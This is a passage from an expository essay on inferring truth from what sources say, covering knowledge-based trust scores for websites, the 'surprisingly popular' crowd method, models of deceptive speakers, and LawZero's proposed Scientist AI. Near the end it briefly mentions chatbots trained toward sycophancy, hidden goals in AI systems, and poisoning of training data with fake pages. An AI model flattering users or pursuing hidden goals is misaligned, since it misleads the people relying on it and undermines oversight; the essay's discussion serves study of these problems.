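Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion records, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than 2 billion web pages. The programs misread pages much more often than the pages were wrong. A model that ignored this would count a program's mistakes as the website's, so the researchers used two kinds of latent variable, one for what is true and one for whether a page makes the claim. The second is a limited way of recording what was said separately from whether it is true.

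In their worked example, five programs read eight pages and reported Obama's nationality as the USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, so a vote would be tied. But the more consistent programs mostly agreed with one another, and after allowing for misreadings, the model inferred that four pages gave his nationality as the USA, two gave it as Kenya and two didn't mention it.

With a reliability of 0.6 for each page and ten possible wrong answers, each page has a weight of

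10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15

The USA has two more pages than Kenya, so it is 15² = 225 times as probable, and its posterior is 0.995. The posterior is this high mostly because errors are spread across ten possible wrong answers. If Kenya were the only wrong answer, each page would have a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the posterior would be 0.69. A rumour is closer to this second case, since the people who get the answer wrong all give the same one.

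The algorithm starts every source at a reliability of 0.8, then alternates between estimating facts and estimating reliabilities, much as before. Because 74% of pages yielded fewer than five records, one version of the model combines these pages with others from the same site.

The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trust. They checked by hand 100 sites scoring above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off-topic, or because the programs had misread them, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

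The failures for triviality suggest that a high score can tell us little about a source's reliability on disputed claims. One of the researchers' examples is a site about Hindi films whose extracted facts are mostly that the films are in Hindi. Such a site could earn a high score without publishing anything that might be wrong. The Flat Earth Society could likewise earn a good score for the names and dates on its pages.

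Setting the model's starting estimates of the sources' reliability by comparing each source with Freebase, a large database of facts, reduced the average squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure that error, so part of the improvement may only be closer agreement with Freebase.

The model treated websites as independent, although some copy from others. Dong and colleagues note that methods for detecting copying did not yet work for billions of sources. The largest test of the idea therefore left out the correction for copying, which had helped most in the bookshop experiment.

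### When the majority is wrong

People can also share an error without copying one another. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to recover the correct answer by also asking each person what percentage of other people will say yes.

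Their method selects the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning the one for which

actual share of votes − average predicted share of votes > 0

People who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who believe the capital is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower.

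Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority answers correctly. In their illustration, the respondents are ideal reasoners who know how the vote would split if the answer were yes and how it would split if the answer were no, but don't know which answer is correct.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would vote yes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
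| Share who would vote yes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Actual yes share | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Someone who votes yes on Philadelphia thinks there is a 2/3 chance that yes is correct, so she predicts that 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86% will vote yes. The votes and confidence are the same for both cities but the correct answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Asking people how sure they are therefore can't replace asking them how others will vote.

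With two possible answers, the correct one gets a larger share of the vote in this model than it would if it were wrong. Each person is unsure which answer is correct, so her prediction is a weighted average of those two shares. The average prediction for the correct answer must therefore be lower than its actual share, unless everyone is already certain.

The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most average predictions on the general knowledge questions were between 40% and 60%, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

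The artworks show how the surprisingly popular method can correct a bias that sensible people share. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting is right to guess that it is cheap. But a majority vote counts that background fact once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of professionals had a 10% chance. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

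Results are weaker for predicting future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. In a study of American football, the method picked 51.4% of winners when applied to all participants, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who scored highest on a football knowledge test, it picked 60.2%, compared with 59.0% for a majority vote. It also slightly outperformed majority vote among tested experts on the 2018 US elections and among well-informed basketball fans, but a statistical forecasting site beat it in all three studies.

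That pattern fits the theory, which requires some respondents to have evidence for the right answer. If all the available evidence supports the wrong answer, as it may have for most doctors who blamed stress for ulcers, the method will return that wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the method finds the best answer given what the respondents know.

The method also depends on accurate predictions of the vote. If 2% of people say that the Earth is flat and the average prediction is 1%, "flat" is surprisingly popular. The proof rules this out by assuming that people know how the vote would split in each case, but real people can underestimate how many Flat Earthers there are. Respondents who find the prediction too hard and answer 50% do less damage, because they only push the result back towards the majority. People may also misreport their predictions to help the answer they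 favour, so Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

Questions with more than two answers need a longer calculation, since several answers can be more popular than predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking several options, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends it to voters who rank only some of them.

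Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one needs only a single question and no record of how each source did on others. But it needs the predictions, and people who write web pages are rarely asked for them. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) adapted the idea to groups of machine classifiers, using machine learning to decide when an answer should count as surprising, and reported better results than with majority voting. A system that reads text might find some predictions in the wording. A writer who begins "Contrary to popular belief" or complains that nobody will listen expects to be in the minority. People who sell miracle cures also write this way, so the wording alone doesn't show that a claim is true.

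## Allowing for speakers who mislead

Dawid and Skene's method treats a source much like an instrument that sometimes gives a wrong reading. This works for an honest clerk, whose error rate doesn't depend on who is listening. But a seller chooses his words for their effect on the buyer, so he may be accurate about the weather and unreliable about his stock. To interpret what he says, a system needs latent variables for whether the claim is true, what he believes, and what he wants the listener to believe.

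### Lying and misleading

Suppose a kettle passed three of ten safety tests. A salesman could mislead a customer about it in several ways.

| What he does | What he tells the customer | Does he believe his words? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | "It passed all ten tests." | no |
| Misleads with true words | "We put it through ten tests before we sold it." | yes |
| Omits the failures | "It passed the tests for heat, damp and leaks." | yes |
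| Ignores the question of truth | "It's the safest kettle in the country." | he has no view |

The philosopher Paul Grice offered an explanation of how true words can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes giving enough information and staying relevant. Mentioning the ten tests would be pointless if the kettle had failed most of them, so the customer concludes that it passed. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher who has written a book on lying and misleading, distinguishes a liar, who says something he believes to be false, from a misleading speaker, who conveys a falsehood without saying it.

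Omission can mislead in the same way. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, so a listener who knows that he always lies can reverse his answer to a yes-or-no question. But she learns nothing about the facts from an indifferent speaker, such as a shopkeeper who gives directions only to get visitors to pass his window.

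### Three passes out of ten

Omission is easy to quantify. Suppose a good kettle passes each test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5, and the customer thinks good and bad are equally likely. The seller runs ten tests, reports exactly three passes whenever he has at least three, and never mentions the other results.

A customer who takes the three passes as a random sample multiplies her odds on "good" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each pass. Her odds end up at 1.6³ ≈ 4.1, which is a probability of 0.80.

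She should instead ask how likely this seller was to make this report. A good kettle gets at least three passes in ten tests with probability above 0.9999. A bad one gets fewer than three with probability (1 + 10 + 45)/1024 = 0.055, so it gets at least three with probability 0.945. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and the posterior is 0.51. Every result he reported was true, but he could almost always have made the same report about a bad kettle.

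| What the customer assumes | Ratio | Probability that the kettle is good |
|---|---|---|
| The three passes are a random sample | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| The seller ran either three tests or ten, with equal probability | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| The seller ran ten tests and picked three passes | 1.06 | 0.51 |

A customer who knows the seller's habit learns almost nothing from his usual report, but if he reports fewer than three passes, the probability that the kettle is good falls to about 0.001.

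A favourable report can even be evidence that the kettle is bad. Suppose the seller instead lists every pass, and the customer knows he ran ten tests. If he lists five, the other five must have failed. The five passes alone would raise the probability that the kettle is good to 0.91. Including the five failures, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, lowers it to 0.10.

### Choosing words for their effect

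The kettle example took the seller's habit as given. The rational speech act model, which psychologists and linguists use to study conversation, derives a speaker's habits from his aims. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) extends the model to speakers who want to persuade.

The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at face value. She rules out every state of the world in which they would be false and keeps her prior odds among the rest. The speaker chooses his words by their effect on her:

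P(u | w, w\*) ∝ exp{α [ln L(w | u) + β ln L(w\* | u)]}

Here u is what he says, w is the true state of the world and w\* is the state he wants her to believe. L is the probability that the literal listener assigns to a state after hearing u. The term with w favours words that lead her to the truth, and the term with w\* favours words that lead her to believe w\*. β sets how much he cares about persuading her, and α sets how consistently he picks the best words. When β is 0, he is the cooperative speaker that Grice described, which is the usual assumption according to *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021).

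A more careful listener, whom researchers call pragmatic, then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w, w\*) P(w)

Suppose the drug company's investigator can say either "some patients improved" or "most patients improved". "Some" is true whether the drug helped many patients or only a few, but "most" is true only if it helped many. The two states are equally likely beforehand, and α is 1.

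| How the listener interprets "some patients improved" | Chance of "some" if most improved | Chance of "some" if few improved | Probability that most improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | not considered | not considered | 0.50 |
| From a speaker who only informs (β = 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| From a speaker who also promotes the drug (β = 1) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |

An investigator who wanted to promote the drug would probably have said "most" if it were true, so "some" is stronger evidence against the drug when he says it.

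The formula can also describe Frankfurt's indifferent speaker if the term that contains w is removed, because the speaker's choice of words then no longer depends on the true state. A speaker who follows the full formula never lies, because a lie would make L(w | u) zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The full formula therefore covers people who mislead by saying true things, but a model of liars needs a different rule for choosing words.

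Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one of the five sticks. The 723 participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show, then acted as the judge.

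The researchers were most interested in weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer". About two-thirds of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, they rated the contestant's case at 34.7 on average, where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. The other third averaged 50.1.

The model predicts this, because if someone who would have shown a longer stick shows a 6-inch one, the 6-inch stick must be the longest. But the researchers did not assign people their expectations, so another difference between the groups, such as how hard they were thinking, may have contributed. In a formal comparison, the model that used each person's expectations fitted the data best, but its lead over the best model that did not represent a speaker was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

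A clever speaker facing a suspicious listener may hold back his strongest argument to seem neutral, as Barnett and colleagues point out. *Under the Influence* cites later research suggesting that listeners do not guard against this. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues propose that giving too many reasons can also arouse suspicion, because the listener infers that the speaker expected disagreement.

Suspicion also slows learning. In Fang and colleagues' model, trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said. This brought them closer to the truth even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them, but they took longer.

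### Inferring knowledge and helpfulness together

The judges in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant wanted. Usually, a listener has to infer the speaker's aims along with everything else. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model how a young child might do this when someone tells her the name of an object. The child is unsure of the correct name (s), whether the informant is knowledgeable (k) and whether he is helpful (h). After hearing him use the name ℓ, she updates all three together:

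P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

The probability that he uses this name depends on his belief, b, which she cannot see, so the model adds up the possibilities:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | k, s)

A knowledgeable informant believes the correct name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant tends to choose the name that will lead the child to share the informant's belief, while an unhelpful one tends to avoid that name.

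What a child learns when an informant names an object depends on what she already knows. If she knows that the object is a ball, she can learn about the informant from the name. She can use the name to learn about the object if she already knows that the informant is well informed and helpful.

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with results from four earlier experiments. Four-year-olds preferred to ask people who had named familiar objects correctly. They favoured their own preschool teacher over a stranger, but switched if the teacher got familiar names wrong and the stranger got them right. When several people disagreed about a new object, they sided with the majority.

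In the experiment on deception, a puppet looked under two cups and then pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. After being warned that the puppet always lied, four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet.

Across the four experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the four-year-olds' choices. Simpler models that considered only knowledge or only helpfulness did not account for all the results. However, the researchers set some of the model's starting beliefs by hand to match the experiments, such as a strong belief that the puppet was deceptive, so the correlation partly reflects those settings.

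In the model, the difference between the ages comes from how helpful children expect people to be. The best-fitting prior probability of helpfulness was 0.6 for four-year-olds and 0.9 for three-year-olds, and the younger children were also modelled as holding this expectation more firmly. Three-year-olds may simply not have understood the word "liar", but in another study they also did not prefer an accurate informant to one who had named nothing, which suggests that they trust people by default.

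A puppet that always lies is easy to correct for, but Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that real deceivers sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive. Adults cope badly with people who mislead them this way. In *Inferring the truth from deception*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) asked about 800 people in each of two experiments to guess the position of a hidden rectangle on a grid. A character named Ellie gave them clues by marking points as inside or outside the rectangle. She could not lie, but in one version she earned more the further their guess was from the truth, and she thought they trusted her.

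In the first experiment, 83% of the people who had read about Ellie's aims correctly described her as unhelpful at the end. Only 5% of those who had to infer her aims from the clues did so. In the second experiment, people also saw the true rectangle after some rounds, but still only 3% of those who hadn't read about her aims described her as unhelpful.

Even the people who recognised that Ellie was unhelpful did not correct for it properly. In the first experiment, they drew rectangles tightly around her points, as if she were helping. In the second, they acted as if she had picked the points at random, and many wrote that they had not known how to interpret the clues. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes this as a bias towards assuming helpful intent, which feedback reduced but did not remove. A machine could do the calculation that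 people found too hard, but it would still need the right model of Ellie's strategy. Current language models can also miss a motive that the text does not point out, as Wu and colleagues found with sponsored videos.

### A mistake or a lie

Suppose an informant calls a ball a shoe. To simplify Shafto and colleagues' model, let there be four possible names. A helpful informant always says what he believes, and a deceptive one picks at random from the other three names. The prior probabilities that the informant is knowledgeable and that he is helpful are both 0.6, as in the fit for four-year-olds.

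| Informant | Prior | Chance of saying "shoe" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the name and is helpful | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the name and is deceptive | 0.24 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| Is ignorant and helpful | 0.24 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| Is ignorant and deceptive | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.22 |

An informed lie is somewhat more probable than an honest mistake, but a child who trusted people a little more at the start would reach the opposite conclusion. Hearing more statements may not settle which it is, because a liar who knows the truth about every bridge in town and always states the opposite would say exactly the same things as an honest man whose beliefs about the bridges are always the opposite of the truth.

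Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's actions alone do not determine what she wants. They describe her by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A chess player who loses every game might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. In symbols, the planner −p acts on any reward function as p would act on its negative, so −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R.

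When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so an observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's real wants from their exact opposite. They also argue, without a full proof, that the correct description is more complex than some absurd ones, such as the theory that a person wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. To rule these out, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

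The result means that an observer cannot separate a speaker's beliefs from their aims using only the speaker's words. It is less of an obstacle to finding out what is true. If the liar and the honest but mistaken man both say that the bridge is closed exactly when it is open, a listener who knows this can infer that it is open without deciding which of them she is talking to. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs to know only how reliable the source is. She can also check the bridge directly, which no one can do with a speaker's reward function.

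But a listener often does not know how reliable the speaker is, and then she faces the mirror-image problem from the previous section. Here, an assumption such as "people mostly tell the truth about ordinary things" serves as the normative assumption. Whether the speaker is mistaken or lying also affects what he is likely to say next. The honest man should change his mind when he sees cars crossing the bridge, while the liar may tell the truth once he has nothing to gain by lying.

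In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system could not tell what a person wanted without a model of her mistakes, even if it had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do in every situation. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce her mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. Christiano also objects to researchers' common assumption that people choose well apart from random noise, because human decisions come from a complicated mixture of processes that it does not describe.

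For testimony, this means a system could predict every sentence a person will write without separating her errors from her knowledge. But her factual errors can be checked independently of what she says. If cars are crossing a bridge that she says is closed, she is wrong, and a system can learn from many such cases when she tends to be wrong. No comparable check shows that she wants the wrong thing. Separating error from knowledge is still difficult for claims that nobody can check, because a model of her mistakes about bridges may not apply to her mistakes about medicine. Christiano makes a similar point about goals, accepting that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving but probably not for designing a city.

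### What helps to separate them

A long record of errors can reveal a liar, because people who are guessing are sometimes right. With four possible names for each object, an ignorant informant is right about a quarter of the time, while an informed liar is never right. If an informant misnames ten familiar objects in a row, the probability that he knows the names and is deceiving the child rises from 0.44 after the first error to 0.91 after the tenth. This calculation assumes that ignorant people guess at random. But an honest person with a false theory can be wrong every time, as a sincere Flat Earther is about the shape of the Earth.

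Comparing what a person says when his interests differ can help distinguish bias from simple error. Suppose that a car dealer overvalues the cars he sells and undervalues the cars he buys. If he had simply misjudged the market, he would tend to err in the same direction on both. The pattern suggests that his interests influence his valuations, although he may have talked himself into believing them. A speaker's expressed confidence also helps. *Do I know that you know what you know?* (Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues, 2012) includes in its model of testimony how certain an informant sounds and how well that certainty matches what she knows. It is easier to learn from someone who hesitates when she is wrong than from someone who always sounds sure.

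Knowing what a speaker stands to gain can reduce or increase trust. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. In the first, with 626 participants, a larger payment to the adviser made people think less of the recommended option, though the effect was weaker when the adviser was someone close to them. In the second, with 555 participants, the payment also indicated a benefit to the listener, as when the two split the bonus for signing up to a credit card. In this case, larger payments made people think more highly of the recommendation.

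The reversal matters because a simple rule (the adviser's benevolence minus his payment) had fitted individual answers in the first experiment slightly better than the full Bayesian model. In the second, the rule's predictions correlated negatively with people's average judgements for all three products, while the Bayesian model's predictions correlated with them at 0.96. The researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the payments were linked, so the result describes people who understood the incentives.

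Incentives affect what advisers say and what listeners believe. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions in turn. They found that competition encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential.

An independent measurement does not depend on the speaker's motives. If the customer tests the kettle once herself, a pass multiplies her odds by 1.6, compared with 1.06 for the seller's three passes. Her own test would raise her probability from 0.51 to 0.63 if the kettle passed and lower it to 0.30 if it failed. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) makes the same distinction for conversations with AI agents. When interests may differ, a speaker's claims about himself, such as that he is an expert, take no effort to make and carry little information, but a listener can judge checkable content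 on its merits.

Measuring the kettle shows whether the seller was wrong, but to tell whether he knew it, the listener needs evidence of what he had seen, such as his test records. The children in the puppet experiment had this kind of evidence because they watched the puppet look under both cups. If it then pointed to the empty one, ignorance could not explain the mistake.

People also give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Suppose someone selling a kettle would admit a fault with probability 0.3 if the kettle had one and 0.01 if it did not. His admission multiplies the odds of a fault by 30. United States courts recognise the same idea in an exception to the hearsay rule, which allows some statements against interest when the speaker cannot testify.

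But the listener has to be right about the speaker's interest. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the seller wants to sell her a more expensive kettle and would report a fault in this one with probability 0.9 whether or not it had one. The ratio then falls from 30 to about 6. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses a story in which a banker, over lunch, contradicts the image his bank has always projected. A trusting listener believes him because of the contradiction, but a strategic listener considers what it took to stage the conversation and infers that the bank must have a great deal to gain from being believed.

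## Scientist AI: training on who said what

In the methods described so far, researchers chose the latent variables in advance, such as whether a claim is true, how reliable a source is or whether an informant wants to help. But a listener might suspect that a banker staged his own indiscretion, an explanation those variables don't cover. In LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, a trained model would itself generate possible explanations as ordinary sentences and estimate the probability of each.

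In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and pursue goals. Their 2026 paper builds on that work, and its main purpose is still safety. Its safety bound and its guardrail, a check that withholds risky answers, concern hidden goals rather than the truth of claims. But the system must also infer what is true from what people say, and a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website illustrates how.

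### Turning a web page into a record

The sentence is the Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The first step, contextualisation, would turn it into a record of a communication act, with its source, venue and date.

Every record must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation a machine has run, or a statement someone has proved. Anything that is not clearly one of these counts as a communication act.

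Readings from gravimeters, which measure the strength of gravity, would be factual observations. They are about 9.78 m/s² near the equator and 9.83 m/s² near the poles. This difference is evidence against the Society's claim that gravity is the ground accelerating upward in one piece, because the reading would then be the same everywhere.

Every record is assigned a probability of 1 in the mathematics. This does no harm for the Society's page, because the record is only that the Society made the claim. An error among the factual observations is more serious. If a faulty instrument leads to a record that gravity in Quito is 9.9 m/s², the system can never discover the mistake, since no later evidence can lower a probability of 1. Recording instead that the instrument displayed 9.9 would leave the true value open, just as recording who made a claim leaves its truth open. Bengio and colleagues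 expect contextualisation to make occasional errors, and they recommend checking data quality and taking extra caution where a mistake would be dangerous.

Deciding what counts as a measurement is also hard, because most measurements would reach the training data in documents that people wrote. A physicist's table of gravity readings is a communication act by the physicist, who may have misread a dial or invented the numbers. Yet some tables like this must count as factual observations, because otherwise there would be little except other testimony to check a person's claims against.

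LawZero's examples do not settle which statements should count as verified facts and which as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues treat a scientific theory that someone communicates as a communication act, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. But they also give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. Both are true, but a builder who applied the same standard in 1975 might have entered "stress causes most stomach ulcers" as a fact, and the system could then never have learned otherwise.

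### The probability that the Predictor estimates

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that y is true given x. LawZero's example is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05. The probability that the Predictor should return is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the full set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before the system uses any of those records. P_n is therefore a posterior probability, like the traveller's 0.82 for the hotel, but based on every record in the training data instead of one stranger's answer. Q(y | x) is the Predictor's estimate of this posterior.

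The prior gives some probability to every possible causal model, which is a complete account of what causes what, written like a computer program. It could favour shorter models, for example by halving the probability for each extra bit of program. A Flat Earther can explain the gravimeter readings by adding a force that varies from place to place. If describing that force took 20 more bits, the theory's prior probability would fall by a factor of about a million (2²⁰).

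No computer could calculate P_n exactly, because there are far too many possible models to add up. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training loss that is zero when Q equals P_n on every question and positive otherwise. They do not give a formula for this loss, which a working system would need to calculate without already knowing P_n. They describe training in general terms as the removal of inconsistencies.

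The loss must depend only on the prior and the fixed set of records, so pleasing people does not lower the Predictor's loss. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes this principle as separating understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds. It would remove the reward that encourages sycophancy in chatbots. If a user writes "I believe that the Earth is accelerating upward", the system should treat this as one more communication act and change its answer only to the extent that the user's opinion is evidence.

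### Explanations written as sentences

A second trained model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help explain a record or answer a question. For the Society's page, it might suggest "Members of the Society trust one another more than they trust scientists." The Predictor then estimates the probability that each suggestion is true, as it would for any other statement. The Explainer is there to save computation, since the system cannot consider every statement that might be relevant.

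Under the paper's Requirement 4.6, whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the possible explanations. For the record of what the Society wrote, it must therefore include "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." This statement is in factual syntax, which Scientist AI reserves for properties of the world. Nobody has entered it as an observation, so it is a latent variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability as part of explaining why the Society wrote what it did.

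Outside mathematics and science, nearly every record in the training data would be a communication act. A system that learned only to predict those records could do well by learning who says what, with almost no practice at judging whether the claims are true. Under Requirement 4.6, every assertion in the data instead gives the Predictor some practice at a factual question, whatever the subject, though it is not yet known whether the Predictor would learn the intended meaning of "true".

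After training, a user could ask two different questions about the Society's claim:

- "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." This is in factual syntax, and the probability should be very low.
- "The Flat Earth Society will state in 2027 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." This is about a communication act, and the probability should be high.

A language model has no such switch, so researchers who use a truth probe have to search the trained model for something that behaves like truth. In Scientist AI, the variable for truth would have a name from the start of training, and anyone could query it by writing the sentence they want to check.

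### A false belief that many people share

A system that explains statements can also explain why many people agree on something false. Suppose it has to explain the Society's page and a thousand posts in which members repeat the claim. The Explainer must propose the claim itself as a possible explanation, but it also proposes the statement that members mostly repeat one another.

The figures in this example are invented. Each of these latent statements has a prior probability of 0.5, which is very generous to the Society. If members mostly repeat one another, the posts appear with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. If members check for themselves, the posts appear with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. The gravimeter readings have a probability of 0.01 if the claim is true, which allows for an extra force, and 0.99 if it is false.

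| Is the claim true? | Do members mostly repeat one another? | Prior | Chance of the posts | Chance of the readings | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The posts alone would raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.67, and the probability that members repeat one another by the same amount. Adding the gravimeter readings cuts the probability of the claim to 0.02 and raises the probability of repetition to 0.99. The gravity measurement is strong evidence about the group's psychology because it makes the claim improbable, which leaves repetition as the more likely explanation for the posts.

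Bengio and colleagues do not work through a case like this, but it follows from their assumption that a model which includes the facts will explain statements better than one without them. They expect this to hold when there is enough data. They add that a single fact can explain statements in many settings. People's tendency to adopt the beliefs of their groups, for example, would help explain what Flat Earthers, sect members, football fans and investors write.

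The low probability depends on the Explainer proposing repetition as an explanation. If it didn't, and the system treated the members as a thousand people who had each checked the claim, only the second and fourth rows of the table would remain and the claim would have a probability of 0.90. Requirement 4.6 forces the Explainer to include the possibility that the claim is true, but nothing forces it to propose reasons why people might make the claim even if it were false.

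People can also use explanations of this kind against true beliefs, as the Society does when it explains away what space agencies say. If the records contained only statements, "they repeat one another" could explain what both sides say. In the example, only the gravimeter readings favour one side over the other. They serve the same purpose as the known answers that rule out the mirror-image solution in Dawid and Skene's method.

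The system could also use the Explainer when it answers a question. Asked about the Society's claim, it might first consider whether members mostly repeat one another, to which the Predictor gives a probability of 0.99. If they do, the probability of the claim is 0.01, and if they do not, it is 0.90. The answer is the weighted average:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02

A real system would sample a few such explanations and average the results. Bengio and colleagues compare this to slow, deliberate reasoning, and the Predictor's direct answers to quick intuition. The slower method lets the system show the statements it relied on. A user who thinks the members do check for themselves could see where the answer came from and which probability to dispute.

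The same reasoning offers some protection against people who plant false claims in training data. A thousand fake pages would enter as a thousand communication acts, which the model could explain either by the claim being true or by somebody flooding the internet with it. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial defence, because an attacker might distort the training data as a whole or fool the program that contextualises it.

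### Compared with a language model

The table compares the proposed system with an ordinary language model. Many experiments have tested how language models behave, but the last column describes only what LawZero intends.

| | Language model | Scientist AI, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the data | Text as people wrote it | Records marked as factual observations or communication acts, with source, venue and date |
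| Training target | The next token in human text, followed by post-training on answers that earn rewards | The posterior probability that a statement is true, given all the records |
| What a query returns | Text that is likely to follow the query, or that would have earned a high reward | A probability that the statement is true, sometimes with the explanations behind it, or no prediction |
| A speaker's error | The model learns to repeat it where people would write it, unless post-training discourages this | The system treats the false statement as an event, which the speaker's evidence, beliefs or aims may explain |

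Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained on true-or-false questions need not lose the skill with language that next-token prediction produces, because the records still contain everything people wrote and only add information about who wrote it. They also show how to recover next-token probabilities from the Predictor's answers.

Take a post that begins "As we all know, the Earth is". For each possible next token, the system can form the statement that the post continues in one of the ways that start with that token. Suppose, to keep it small, that the post could continue in only three ways:

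| How the post continues | Probability |
|---|---|
| "flat." | 0.5 |
| "flat, and they know it." | 0.2 |
| "round." | 0.3 |

The statement that the next token is "flat" is true in the first two cases, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and "round" gets 0.3. A language model that had learned the same distribution would give the same probabilities. The Predictor could therefore imitate a Flat Earther when asked how a Flat Earther's post would continue, while giving a low probability to the claim, written in factual syntax, that the Earth is flat.

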